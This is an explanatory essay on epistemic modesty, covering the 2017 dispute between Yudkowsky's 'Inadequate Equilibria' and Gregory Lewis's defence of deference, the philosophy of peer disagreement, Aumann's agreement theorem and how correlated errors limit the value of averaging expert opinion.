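# Epistemic modesty versus trusting your own judgment, and the charge that the AI safety field is incompetent

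## The dispute of 2017 and the terms it uses

Epistemic modesty means letting other people's views, and facts about people in one's own position, affect one's confidence in a belief. Almost everyone does this to some degree. The dispute is over how far it should go, and above all when a person may conclude that they know better than the recognized experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, wrote that this question had obsessed him as much as it had Yudkowsky.

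In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people should not distrust their own reasoning merely because experts or peers disagree with it. His opening case was his own opinion that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. He is not an economist and had formed this opinion by reading economics blogs. In *Hero Licensing*, a supplement to the book, he expected most readers to know him for either his work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, or his popular Harry Potter fan fiction. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he posed some of the early research problems in alignment.

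Gregory Lewis, who then researched global biological risks, wrote the main defense of the opposite view, *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that on nearly every question, people should give their own opinion scarcely any weight and adopt an idealized consensus of experts. Lewis and Yudkowsky had largely the same readers. Both posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used by a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that Yudkowsky had started.

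### Order of events

Yudkowsky posted his first chapter, "Inadequacy and Modesty", to the Effective Altruism Forum late on October 28, 2017. Lewis's essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, went up there about twenty-one hours later, by the timestamps on GreaterWrong (2017), a site that mirrors the forum. Lewis did not write it as a rebuttal. He never mentions the book, and he thanks ten people for discussion and criticism, which would have been hard to gather in a day. One of the first commenters complimented him on the timing. He does address an argument like Yudkowsky's, spending some paragraphs on the idea that bad incentives let an outsider predict which experts will go wrong. Thinking Complete's *Epistemic modesty*, a blog post that started from Yudkowsky's book, makes points very close to Lewis's, but the blogger noticed his essay only after finishing.

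The rest of the book came out in stages. In its *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated November 3, MIRI linked to two chapters and promised the others within two weeks. The third and fourth chapters, on why institutions fail and how to live with that, followed between November 4 and 9, according to GreaterWrong. The chapters on modesty itself came last: "Blind Empiricism" on November 12, "Against Modest Epistemology" on November 14, and "Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence" on November 16, the day the book went on sale. Lewis had therefore published two weeks before Yudkowsky set out his detailed case against modesty.

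On November 21, Yudkowsky added "Hero Licensing", which discusses the standing that others demand before they let someone attempt, or expect to do, something exceptional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz followed on November 27 with "You Have the Right to Think". Three days later, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Book Review* (2017) on Slate Star Codex. He admired the account of failing institutions but called the part about modesty the book's biggest disappointment, because he thought Yudkowsky had never properly addressed how often deference is useful.

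Lewis and Yudkowsky used the word "modesty" somewhat differently. Lewis was defending a rule about how confident to be, while Yudkowsky was attacking a family of attitudes that included the advice not to expect to do anything unusually well, since one may be deluding oneself. A person could follow Lewis's rule and still spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong, on the chance that it is right. Some of Yudkowsky's criticism of timid entrepreneurs and researchers is therefore not an argument against Lewis's thesis.

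### Terms

Lewis uses an everyday example to show that some modesty is nearly beyond dispute. Suppose someone believes the bins go out on Thursday, with a credence of 0.9, where credence is how probable they think something is on a scale from 0 to 1. On Tuesday they leave for work and see that all the neighbors have put their bins out. This gives them a reason to doubt their belief, and perhaps enough reason to put their own bins out at once, even though no neighbor has offered an argument.

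Each neighbor is your epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right about the question at hand. Someone can be your peer on one question and not on another, so a neighbor who is your peer about bins may know far more than you do about tax. If your credence in Thursday drops to 0.1 once you weigh what the neighbors think, 0.1 is your all-things-considered credence. Your credence "by your own lights" is still 0.9, the figure your memory alone would support. Lewis wants people to keep track of both credences.

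Lewis's other everyday example is a mother who plans to start day-trading tomorrow. She will short Google, or bet that its share price will fall, because she is sure the company is heading for a crash. Her children could go through Google's business with her and argue that the price is fair, which would be an argument on the inside view, a judgment reached from the details of the case. Instead, they ask whether she really expects to win a bet against hedge funds with better information and more computers. They tell her that people who day-trade mostly make little money, and that the internet is full of winners' stories because nobody hears from those who went bust. These are arguments on the outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases or similar people have turned out, and they don't address whether Google is overpriced.

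A person can follow the outside view even when they can't find a flaw in the argument against it. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander recalls that his father came home from every time-share presentation convinced that he should buy one. When the family reminded him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, he replied that the salespeople had explained why theirs was different. In the end he still found the presentation persuasive but declined to buy, because he had accepted that he was typical of the people whom time-share presentations impress.

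That group is his reference class, the set of similar cases from which an outside view takes its base rate. The mother's reference class is amateur day traders. If she had spent twenty years as a stock analyst, she could reasonably argue for a narrower class with a better record, and someone would have to decide whether twenty years was enough to justify it. Much of the dispute is about how to choose the reference class. Rule M, Yudkowsky's formal statement of the modesty he rejects, forbids any such narrowing when people judge their own reliability.

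Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A commuter who says on a hundred mornings that the train is 80 percent likely to be on time is well calibrated if it is on time on about eighty of them. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives heads a 50 percent chance on every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated but cannot predict the next toss. Measuring calibration takes many predictions, so a single famous success or blunder is weak evidence of how well calibrated someone is.

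### The experiments behind the outside view

Psychologists call people's tendency to expect to finish things sooner than they do the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky's evidence for the outside view comes from research on this tendency that Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published in 2002. They asked one group of people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only when they expected to finish, said four days before on average. Both groups finished, on average, three days before Christmas. Students who expected to hand in an assignment ten days before the deadline finished it one day before. When the researchers asked them when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

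The students already knew the right answer and did not use it. The shoppers who thought more about the particulars made worse forecasts, off by an average of over four days, compared with one day for the others. This is good evidence for consulting the record when planning a familiar task, and Yudkowsky accepts it as such.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about disagreement with experts, because nobody in them was contradicting anybody. Each student had an obvious reference class, their own earlier assignments, and remembered how those had gone. Someone who thinks a central bank has blundered has no such obvious class to consult. Yudkowsky objects that new situations may have no relevantly similar cases, or several rival sets of them, and that each side then insists on the set that favors it. He calls this "reference class tennis". Applying the findings to critics of central banks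 requires a further claim, that people who believe they have caught experts in an error form a class with a known and poor record. Lewis believes this, and writes that most mavericks who think they have evidence against a consensus are mistaken, though he gives no count.

In the comments under his essay, Lewis reduced the view he opposes to two claims. The first is that on a fair number of subjects, the recognized experts are so badly placed to find the truth that a reasonable outsider could do better. The second is that the outsider can reliably tell which subjects these are. Lewis conceded that if both claims are true, one may bet confidently against the experts on those subjects; otherwise, he held, modesty is the better policy. He thought a track record would be the best way to settle the matter, and he considered the record of Yudkowsky and his circle poor, while his correspondent considered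 it strong.

This division of the problem is useful because someone could easily grant that many fields are in bad shape and still doubt that outsiders can tell which ones. It does not remove the difficulty entirely, because, as Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex, a person who trusts their own opinion only under certain conditions must also trust their own opinion about whether those conditions hold.

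### The debate before 2017

Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. GreaterWrong dates "The Proper Use of Humility" to December 1 of that year and "The Modesty Argument" to December 10. LessWrong's *Modesty Argument* defines the modesty argument as the claim that two rational people who have common knowledge of a disagreement about a simple fact should each move their probability toward the other's until they agree. (Common knowledge means that each knows of the disagreement, knows that the other knows, and so on without end.) The argument draws on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities and update them correctly on evidence cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but did not think that human beings could use it as a procedure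 for resolving disagreements. In the thread under his post on Overcoming Bias, he replied that ideal reasoners never get into such a disagreement, so people who make themselves agree are copying a surface feature without the process that produces it. Hanson answered that people can recognize an error without knowing the ideal correction. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its denial 0.9, the two add up to more than 1, and it is fair to suggest scaling them down to 3/12 and 9/12 even if those are not the ideal numbers. He considered meeting in the middle a suggestion of the same kind. He added that the impression that the other side is obviously wrong is very unreliable evidence that it is wrong. According to LessWrong's *Modest Epistemology*, the same difference came up in their 2008 debate about how suddenly AI might overtake humanity, and the book of that debate by Hanson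 and Yudkowsky includes posts on disagreement.

Hal Finney, a software developer who took part in the 2006 thread, found a counterexample to the rule that people who disagree should move toward each other. Two hidden coins land heads. The first was weighted to fall heads 60 percent of the time and the second was fair. One person learns how the first coin fell and puts the chance of two heads at 50 percent; the other learns how the second fell and puts it at 60. When they exchange these figures, each can infer that the other saw heads, since tails would have meant an answer of zero, and both go to 100 percent. Finney nevertheless favored far more deference than most people in the debate. He proposed what he called philosophical majoritarianism, which meant starting from the average opinion of humanity on most issues and leaving it only for good and convincing reasons. He did not count the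 fact that his own opinion seemed sound to him as such a reason. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed a more selective starting point. In Lewis's summary, "elite common sense" forms a prior, the probability one holds before looking at the particular evidence, and one should hesitate to depart from it without good reason. Finney and Beckstead both allowed a strong argument to move a person away from the starting point. Lewis's strong modesty mostly rules this out, because under it the argument that convinces you counts for no more than the opinion of one other peer.

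### The bearing on AI safety

*Inadequate Equilibria* is not about AI, but MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) ranked it among the institute's most important nontechnical publications because it explains the background assumptions MIRI uses to judge whether a project or strategy is promising. Yudkowsky gives the example of the years before 2015, when almost no academics worked on alignment, and asks whether he should have inferred that there was nothing useful to do. He did not, and a field of researchers and organizations has since grown up around the problem. In 2022 he judged that this field, too, was getting nowhere on its central task of aligning systems smarter than people. He had earlier disagreed with universities that had hardly looked at the subject, but now he was disagreeing with people who worked on it for a living. Settling the dispute by deferring to the experts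 requires first deciding how far Yudkowsky, who posed some of the field's early problems, counts as one.

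## The case for deferring to peers and experts

Under Lewis's strong modesty, your own conviction counts no more than any one peer's, so your credence depends mostly on what your peers and people better placed to judge believe. He means this both as a principle and as everyday advice. In practice, he recommends finding the group with the best claim to expertise on the question and believing what its members agree on. If they disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer, however good one of the arguments looks to you.

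One of his examples is the minimum wage. In a poll, 38 American economists split about evenly on whether a minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers their jobs, and they still leaned toward having one. Yet an introductory economics course seems to offer a decisive argument against it: an employer will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the legal minimum, and both of them lose. The economists presumably remember that argument, so a student should infer that they know something further, even without knowing what it is.

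### Adam, Beatrice and Oliver

Lewis's main argument concerns Adam and Beatrice, who are perfect peers and disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They argue until each knows everything the other counts as evidence, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Oliver knows only these two figures and that Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges. He has no reason to favor either, so he settles on 0.6. If the pair had the same argument about thousands of other trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference each time than by leaning toward one of them.

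We can confirm this by scoring each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04, Beatrice 0.36 and Oliver 0.16. If it is not, they score 0.64, 0.16 and 0.36. Either way, Oliver's score is 0.04 lower than the average of the other two. Since peers do equally well over many trees, he scores better than both in the long run, and no uneven weighting of their two opinions would improve his score.

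Adam and Beatrice can reason as Oliver does. Adam gives the shape of the leaves much more weight than Beatrice does, and neither can understand the other's judgment. Since they are equally good at this, each is as likely as the other to be the one missing something. The right credence on their shared evidence can't depend on which of them is assessing it, so they should both move to 0.6.

Lewis argues that Adam should not adjust upward from 0.6 for the leaves, even though he has examined the tree and Oliver has not. The leaves are already the reason for Adam's 0.8, so adjusting for them again would count them twice. If Adam goes from 0.6 back up to 0.7, he in effect gives his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

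### The equal weight view and its critics

Philosophers had been arguing about such cases for more than a decade. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, treated disagreement as good news because people have limited evidence and do not always respond to it well, and an equally able person who disagrees gives them a chance to catch their mistakes. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, used a story about horse races to defend what he called the "equal weight view", which holds that peers' opinions count equally with one's own.

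You and a friend watch a long series of close races and each write down the winners, but nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70 percent confident that you were right whenever the two of you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes, and therefore that you were the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion without checking any results, even if you really did judge the races better.

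Elga's exact rule is more flexible than splitting the difference. Before thinking a question through, you can estimate how likely you would be to be right if you and another person disagreed about it in particular circumstances. If you then disagree in those circumstances, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. A peer is someone you would expect to be right half the time when you disagree. The circumstances can include how the other answer strikes you. In an example Elga takes from Christensen, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected an answer that looked crazy to you to be wrong, so you may keep to your $28. But suppose your friend finds your answer just as crazy, and in past clashes of this kind each of you has had to back down about half the time. Then you should be only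 50 percent confident that you are right.

Elga argues that the equal weight view would not force people to give up nearly every conviction they have about politics or philosophy, even though they have intelligent friends who disagree. He gives the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are basic to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. Ann therefore thinks Beth is less likely to be right when they disagree about abortion, so Beth is not her peer on the question. Elga adds that where disagreement is shallower, his view still demands much more deference than most people show.

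This answer defends the equal weight view by making it much weaker than strong modesty. Elga's definition lets anyone who disagrees with a field about enough connected matters stop counting its members as peers, which is what Lewis wants to prevent. Lewis judges people's standing by things Oliver could see, such as intelligence, relevant knowledge and past record. Much of the dispute over modesty is about which of these two ways of identifying peers is right.

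Philosophers on the steadfast side of the debate think a person may sometimes keep their view when a peer disagrees. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that someone in Oliver's position should split the difference, but denies that Adam and Beatrice are in that position, because they still have the evidence. In his own example, two peers study the same evidence and arrive at credences of 0.8 and 0.2, when the evidence supports 0.2. The equal weight view would move both of them to 0.5 whatever the evidence supported. Kelly finds it strange that evidence should stop mattering as soon as people have reacted to it. In another example, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, they are entitled to 0.8 after they meet, although neither had a good reason for a credence that high.

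Kelly still thinks you should take your peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. The proof is sound, but each of them independently says it isn't. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that the mistake is theirs. And if the whole profession's disagreement should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should already have lowered it slightly. Kelly's Total Evidence View holds that reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it, in proportions that vary from case to case. When there are enough independent peers, their opinions almost entirely determine what it is reasonable to believe.

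Kelly asks which belief is reasonable, while Lewis wants a policy that gets people close to the truth, so to some extent they are answering different questions. The policy "stand firm if you read the evidence correctly" is not much help, because people who misread the evidence will also think they should stand firm. Kelly does say that people who reason well are usually aware of it. If so, they should be right more often in the disagreements where they feel surest. Their past disagreements could confirm this, and Elga's rule would then let them count it in their own favor. Kelly's point is strongest where people can go back and check, as with a proof, and weakest where they disagree about how much each consideration should count, which Lewis thinks is true of most disputes.

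### Does modesty refute itself?

Lewis says that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his. If a modest person should believe what most experts believe, and most experts on disagreement reject modesty, then a modest person should reject it too. The philosopher Weatherson makes the same kind of objection to the equal weight view, because equally talented people disagree about that view itself.

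Lewis admits that this counts against him and offers what he calls incomplete defenses. One is that his opponents may not be contradicting him, since they mostly argue that a person is entitled to stand firm, not that people who stand firm are more often correct. Modesty might be more popular among those who care only about accuracy. But he acknowledges that a modest person should also consult others about whether to care only about accuracy.

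His broader defense is that many respectable theories go wrong when applied to themselves. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct can weigh the theories by their plausibility, but may also be unsure about that method of weighing. Milder forms of deference have the same problem. Only people who ignore disagreement altogether avoid it completely, and they would not reconsider which day the bins are collected even if all their neighbors had already put theirs out. He therefore asks people to be modest about everything except modesty, which he calls inelegant. He grants that a proper solution might favor some intermediate view over his own.

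Christensen has the same problem. He joked about it in an interview with 3:16 AM, saying he was significantly less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but probably still a bit more confident than the view allowed.

The objection shows that Lewis made an exception to his rule because he was convinced by an argument that doesn't convince most of the relevant experts, which is what he tells other people not to do. It doesn't show that modest people have less accurate beliefs, since a rule can work well even if most experts don't believe in it. Lewis could reply that any method needs a fixed starting point and that an opinion about macroeconomics is not one. That is fair, but it means he has to trust his own judgment about where to start.

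### Aumann's theorem and what it needs

Lewis cites Aumann's theorem to support his claim that Adam and Beatrice should end up with the same credence. Aumann (1976) stressed in *Agreeing to Disagree* that the result holds even if two people with the same prior have since learned quite different things.

The proof starts with all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge between the two people. In each one, the first person's information, whatever it is, leads to the same probability for the event, *p*. The probability of the event across all these situations together is therefore also *p*. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's probability, *q*. Since the two people share a prior, *p* and *q* are both the probability of the same event in the same set of situations, so they are equal.

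Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which we can picture as a ball hidden in one of four boxes. Ruth and Sam each estimate the probability that the ball is in either box 1 or box 4. Ruth learns whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and Sam learns only whether it is in box 4. The ball is in box 1. Ruth knows that it is in 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Sam knows that it is in 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but the two figures still differ.

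Ruth and Sam now announce their probabilities. From Sam's 1/3, Ruth learns that the ball is not in box 4. If she had known that it was in 3 or 4, she would now be sure it was in 3, and her probability would fall to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Sam learns that the ball is in 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well. They now agree at Ruth's original figure, not halfway between the two.

The theorem therefore doesn't support the halfway point, which Lewis has to derive from the equality of Adam and Beatrice. It also doesn't quite fit their case. Ideal reasoners who had a common prior and had shared all their evidence would agree. Adam and Beatrice still disagree, so their priors must differ or at least one of them must have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes neither is true. Aumann knew that people who respect one another often disagree heartily. He thought this might be evidence that their priors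 differ, though they might also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work that extends the result to more realistic conditions. Suppose John and Mary look out of neighboring windows as a car speeds away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. The result doesn't require them to be certain of each other's honesty, because a small doubt about it justifies only a small difference of opinion. They don't have to be perfect reasoners either, so long as each can imagine being one and tries to come close to what that ideal self would believe. If John says the car was six years old and Mary then says three, she shouldn't be able to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three if they are listening to each other. In practice she usually can, because people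 tend to stay near their first estimate.

Cowen and Hanson can't drop the assumption of a common prior. They suspect that people's priors differ mainly in that each person starts out assuming they reason better than others do. Genes could hardly encode opinions on every topic people argue about, but they could encode that single assumption, and accidents of mood and framing would then produce the particular disagreements. People readily criticize this assumption when others make it, so Cowen and Hanson call most disagreements dishonest, meaning that the people involved break standards they apply to everyone else. Cowen and Hanson add that if nature could as easily have given Mary's starting assumptions to John and his to her, she has little reason to prefer her own.

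Cowen and Hanson also tried to estimate how many people are free of this fault. Suppose one in ten thousand of two billion people were free of it, and each person had a hundred conversations long enough for two such people to recognize each other. About a thousand pairs would then no longer have disagreements of this kind. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from some relationships like those within a cult or between a fan and an idol. Readers therefore have little reason to think they are among the exceptions.

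This is a strong argument that something is wrong when equals go on disagreeing, but it is much less useful as a guide to what to believe. Cowen and Hanson point out that you can't agree with everyone, since other people disagree with each other, and that there are many ways to define a middle position. They suggest disagreeing only with people who show more signs of self-deception than you do, but they warn that self-deceived people would pick the signs that count against their opponents, and they offer no general recipe.

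### Where plain averaging fails

Averaging two people's estimates can fail because it loses the information each estimate gives the other person. In Hal Finney's two-coin example, two people with estimates of 50 and 60 percent both became certain after exchanging them, whereas averaging would have left them at 55 percent.

The same thing happens in less contrived cases. Aumann describes two people who each toss the same coin once, without knowing its bias. Both start out considering every possible bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one head should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and someone who has seen one tail should put it at 1/3. If one person saw a head and the other a tail, both should end at 1/2, which is the average of their estimates. But if both saw heads, averaging leaves them at 2/3, when the two heads they have seen between them justify 3/4. When two people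 agree for separate reasons, both should often become more confident than either was alone.

Averaging also makes the result depend on whether people compromise before or after they see new evidence. Suppose Adam and Beatrice compromise on 0.6 and then find something under the tree that is four times as likely to be there if the tree is an oak. Their credence rises to about 0.86. If they had found it first, Adam would have gone to 0.94 and Beatrice to 0.73, and their compromise would have been about 0.83, even though the evidence and their initial opinions are the same. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) traces two unwelcome consequences of Elga's framework to this kind of order dependence. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, tried several ways of stating "equal weight" in terms of probability and found that the most obvious ones are untenable.

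Lewis knows that straight averaging is not quite right, but he hopes that a better rule will give nearly the same results. This hope is reasonable for Adam and Beatrice, because they have already shared their evidence. But he also recommends the middle to people who have only heard each other's figures, and for them the right answer may be higher or lower than both. This doesn't justify ignoring other people. In Finney's case, each person should revise their figure much more than averaging would require after hearing the other's.

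### Crowds that share their errors

Lewis also argues that averaging many judgments reduces error. If a thermometer is unreliable, you can take several readings and average them. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer than nearly all of the individual guesses. In his simple model, guesses scatter around the true figure, and the typical error of the average is that of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. So the average of ten guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate.

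This holds only if the guessers err independently. If they all look at the jar from the same side, or read the same misleading label, averaging will not remove the error they share. Let each guess have variance *s*², so that *s* is its typical error, and let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the sum of *n* guesses is *ns*² plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*², the second part coming from all the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

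*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. If *r* is 0.3, the typical error of the average cannot fall below about 0.55*s*, however many people are included.

Suppose a thinker from outside the group is twice as accurate as any one of its members, with a typical error of *s*/2, and her errors are independent of theirs. The most accurate combined estimate weights her guess and the group's average in inverse proportion to their variances. The table gives the results for a group of a hundred. Its last row is for an outsider who is only as accurate as one member but whose errors are also independent of the group's.

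| | Independent members (*r* = 0) | Members with shared errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the group's average | 0.10*s* | about 0.55*s* |
| Number of independent guesses it is worth | 100 | about 3 |
| Best weight for an outsider twice as accurate as a member | about 4% | about 55% |
| Best weight for an outsider as accurate as a member | about 1% | about 23% |

The figures of 0.3 and "twice as accurate" are illustrative, not measured from any real group of experts. The calculation also assumes that the members are estimating a quantity, that their guesses have no overall bias, that all members are equally accurate, and that every pair of guesses is equally correlated.

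Even so, it reveals a gap in strong modesty. If everyone's errors are independent, an outsider who is as good as each member should count for no more than one of them. If the members share errors that the outsider doesn't, she should count for much more, even though she is no better than they are. Lewis accepts that independence matters, and he discounts the popularity of belief in God because people mostly don't arrive at it independently. But he also says that your conviction should weigh no more than one other peer's, which rules out giving the outsider this extra weight.

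Kelly says that large numbers of peers can swamp the original evidence, but he makes the same qualification, that their agreement counts for less if they did not reach it independently. Elga holds that if 99 equally good arithmeticians independently get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident in theirs. Independence is a realistic assumption in that case, but less so for people who share a training and a literature. Thinking Complete raised a puzzle about the symmetry argument. If a single peer can lower your confidence from any level to 50 percent, the opinions of billions of people ought to make all dissent irrational. Shared error partly solves this puzzle, because a billion guessers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are hardly more accurate than a hundred.

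The 55 percent weight applies only to a dissenter who is twice as accurate as a member of the group and whose errors are independent. Yudkowsky got his opinion of the Bank of Japan from economics blogs, so it was likely to share the bloggers' mistakes. Overrating your own accuracy can also make your estimate much worse. Suppose you give your own guess 55 percent of the weight but are only half as accurate as a member of the group. Your typical error will be about 1.13*s*, about twice what you would get by adopting the group's average. If you are exactly as accurate as a member, the same weighting increases your typical error only slightly, from 0.55*s* to about 0.60*s*.

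### Choosing the experts

Most of the people Lewis wants you to listen to are your superiors on the question rather than your peers, because they have studied it for years. He compares an ordinary person to a sundial and the experts to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds almost nothing, so you and the experts should both go by the clock.

How much you should defer depends on how much more accurate the expert is. By the same weighting as before, if an expert's typical error is a tenth of yours and the two of you err independently, your estimate should get about 1 percent of the weight. If the expert's typical error is half of yours, your estimate should get 20 percent. Nearly total deference makes sense for a layperson asking an engineer about a bridge, but less sense for a statistician reading a medical paper that relies on statistics.

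You may also know something the expert doesn't. Elga imagines someone who has been secretly seeding the clouds when the weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. He should ask what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, which lets him correct her 5 percent without relying on his own ideas about weather. Lewis similarly advises people who think they have a new argument to estimate what the experts would believe after hearing it, allowing for how often such arguments turn out to be weak or already familiar. They should then publish it and see whether anyone changes their mind. If the experts are unmoved, he thinks the author should usually conclude that the argument was weaker than it seemed. Whether an outsider can ever explain away the experts' lack of interest belongs to a separate dispute about when whole fields go wrong.

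Deferring to experts first requires knowing who they are. Lewis's best example comes from Eric Drexler, who commented on his essay. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether anyone would soon build an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than those in use, experts on explosives would generally have said no. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, who were building the atomic bomb, would have said yes. Someone who chose experts by job title would have deferred to the explosives experts and been confidently wrong.

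Religion raises the same problem with three groups. Most people believe in God and most philosophers do not, but most philosophers of religion do. Prompted by Carl Shulman, another of his commenters, Lewis published his own credence that God exists, which was about 0.1. He discounted the general public because their beliefs are not independent, and philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to take up the subject. He was unwilling to go much lower because some very able and careful people are religious. He put the chance that anyone has ever achieved cold fusion at about one in 100,000 because scientists in general reject it so strongly. These figures may well be sensible, but the one for religion depended mostly on whom he discounted. Lewis acknowledges that such adjustments can be fudge factors that let people reach the answer they already favored.

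For hard cases he suggests finding out whether the rival groups have talked to each other and, if so, which side changed its mind. One can also look for a third party that heard both. The American and German governments acted as if the physicists were right, but in secret, so an ordinary outsider could not have used this test when it mattered. The outsider would have had to recognize that the question depended on the atomic nucleus and not on chemistry, which is already a judgment about physics.

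Lewis concedes that choosing the expert class in this way starts to look like taking the inside view. As a compromise, he proposes using your own judgment to decide which considerations a question depends on, then deferring to experts on each one. For example, astronomers who doubted that space travel was possible agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it required, but the rocket scientists were the experts on whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. Lewis thinks this still counts as strong modesty, and it probably does for a question that divides up so neatly. But when people disagree mainly about what the question depends on, the compromise leaves the disputed part to your own judgment.

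## Which facts about yourself count as evidence of your reliability

Under Lewis's compromise, people still rely on their own judgment for part of a hard question, so they need some idea of how good that judgment is. They could estimate this from how often people in general are right, or from what sets them apart, such as their training, methods or past successes. Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed most sharply about how much a person may count those things in their own favor.

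Philosophers call such facts higher-order evidence, because they bear on how well someone has reasoned and only indirectly on the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives as examples lack of oxygen, drugs, fatigue, bias and disagreement from someone equally well informed. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, imagines a pilot flying a small plane over Alaska who works out from the gauges that there is enough fuel to reach Sitka. The pilot then notices that the plane is above 13,000 feet, where thin air impairs reasoning. The pilot should now be less sure about the fuel, even if the sums are correct.

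### The black box and the crackpot

In "Against Modest Epistemology", Yudkowsky describes pressing a defender of modesty to state the view formally. The defender suggested that we think of our brain as a black box that receives input from the world and outputs our opinions. On this view, everybody else has a box too, and we got ours at random, so we can't start by assuming that it is more accurate than average.

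Yudkowsky replied that he had not started by assuming this. He had learned Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which helped him notice when other people broke it and try to follow it himself. He had read about sunk costs, meaning time and money already spent that can't be recovered, and had practiced ignoring them. He expected to do somewhat better than people who hadn't put as much effort into this.

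The usual response is that any crackpot could say the same, since crackpots also think they reason unusually well and have their own explanations. Someone once asked Yudkowsky, "But then what do you say to the Republican?", meaning that if he may overrule the experts, so may people whose politics he dislikes. He also quotes a dialogue by the blogger Ozy Brennan, in which one speaker says they have found a way to take over the world using only a toothpick and the power of the mind. When the other objects that nobody has ever done it, the first says the people who tried were irrational. The other points out that those people thought they were rational too. The first replies that the difference is being right, and the other says those people also thought they were right.

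Yudkowsky's main answer is Flon's law, the programmers' saying that no programming language will ever make it even slightly hard to write bad code. People who design a language mainly to stop bad programmers don't produce a good one, and he thinks the same is true of advice about thinking. A determined crackpot can misuse any advice, and will ignore advice to be modest anyway. This is a good reason not to design advice around crackpots, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether they are one.

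Yudkowsky gives that person a more direct answer, which he takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A good reasoner uses all the available evidence and doesn't leave out a fact because of the conclusion it supports. If you know Bayes's rule, you should estimate the accuracy of people who know it, not of people in general.

He wrote Rule M to show what a modest person would have to say instead. The rule applies to a broad class of people, such as everyone who thinks their way of forming beliefs is better than average. Some of them trust the Bible, some trust the words of Muhammad, and some trust Bayes's rule because anyone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Most believe they are unlike the rest and make fewer mistakes. Under Rule M, each of them should expect to err at *F*, the average error rate of the whole class, and none of them may ask how often people in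 their own subgroup err.

### What Rule M would imply

Yudkowsky asked the defender of the black-box picture why he didn't believe in God, since most people's boxes output that belief. "No," he replied. "Just no." Yudkowsky then asked why he himself couldn't say "just no" to an interpretation of quantum mechanics he disagreed with. If all boxes count equally, everyone should average their opinion with the believers' and end up perhaps 80 percent confident that God exists. The defender could listen only to the National Academy of Sciences, most of whose members don't believe in God, but then believers could listen only to their priests.

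His next example is an AI system far more intelligent than any human being. Many psychiatric patients have believed this about themselves, and so far they have all been wrong. The AI remembers in detail how engineers built and trained it, but a patient may remember in detail how God chose him. If the AI can't count the differences between its memories and the patient's as evidence, it has to conclude that it is a patient.

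The same reasoning applies to anyone who is awake. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers often think they are awake. Under Rule M, you can't use the differences between being awake and dreaming, so you should think there is a 33 percent chance that you are asleep now. That is the chance if sleepers always think they are awake. If they did so for only two hours of an eight-hour night, it would be 2 in 18, or about 11 percent, which is still absurd. Yudkowsky argues that a person who is awake has evidence of it, even if a dreamer couldn't make good use of the same evidence, just as he can work out that he isn't a rock even though a rock couldn't work out that it is one.

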